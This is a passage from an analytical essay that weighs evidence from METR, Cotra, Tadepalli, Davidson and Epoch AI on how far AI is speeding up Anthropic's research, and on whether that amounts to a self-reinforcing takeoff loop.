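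Cotra notes that this fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff that AI makes them about twelve times as productive, but the agreement is weak support. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey about AI use provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. METR's previous research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

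Anthropic may also have needed less help from AI than Cotra calculates. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the acceleration, but companies also use computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which

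software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

Doubling the pace takes 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5 times as much labour if research computing stays on its old trend, but only twice as much if research computing doubles as well. After allowing for the extra computing power, Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

A feedback loop that depends partly on buying more chips can run only as fast as the chips arrive, so it is much less suited to a takeoff in days or weeks.

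### Does each round drive the next?

Even on METR's figures, AI contributes less than the half share of progress that marks Bostrom's crossover. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI contributes 40% of the current pace. On Tadepalli's figures it contributes less than 25%. These shares are rough, because some of the progress needs both AI and people, and the earlier pace also included some help from AI.

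The figures allow a rough test of the third requirement too, using the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that research productivity rises by about 9% per point on Epoch AI's index, against the 15% that the loop would need. Epoch AI describes the leading models as gaining 14 points a year since September 2024. At 1.9 times that pace, a company's models would gain about 27 points in a year. The corresponding rises in productivity are

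1.09^27 ≈ 10, and 1.15^27 ≈ 44.

So Cotra's tenfold increase almost exactly matches the earlier estimate of 9% and falls well short of what the loop would need. The calculation assumes that Anthropic's index uses the same units as Epoch AI's and that the whole increase happened within one year. If some of it happened earlier, the gain per point was even smaller. But the gain per point had been rising, so the loop could still become strong enough.

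Tom Davidson divides the loop differently in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), into three links: a better model adds to research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces a better model. He thinks the METR assessment is strong evidence that the first link works. The evidence on the second link has changed his mind less. A doubled pace rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large speed-up, but the shortage could still become severe later. He has become slightly more optimistic about the third link, because some recent progress came from researchers finding how well reinforcement learning worked. He concludes that progress might or might not keep accelerating once AI does all the research.

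That seems a better reading than Cotra's "naive extrapolation", which leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that progress will keep accelerating, but a single year at twice the old pace is equally consistent with a one-time increase in pace. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That is some evidence for continued acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

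Another year of data would distinguish the two much better, especially if companies reported how much computing power they used for experiments. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that laboratories publish how they divide their computing power and how much of their AI research is done by AI. The second number is of limited use, because even a small share of the work left to people could be the bottleneck. Epoch AI's more detailed scheme divides AI research into over sixty tasks and rates the automation of each from 0 to 5. It would show which tasks people still have to do, but not how much each one delays the rest.

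AI can also surpass people without AI systems doing the research. Human engineers built chess programs that surpassed the world champion, and people did most of the research behind the models that Anthropic was improving before October 2025. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic would still have made the past year's gains at the old pace, but in about 1.9 years.
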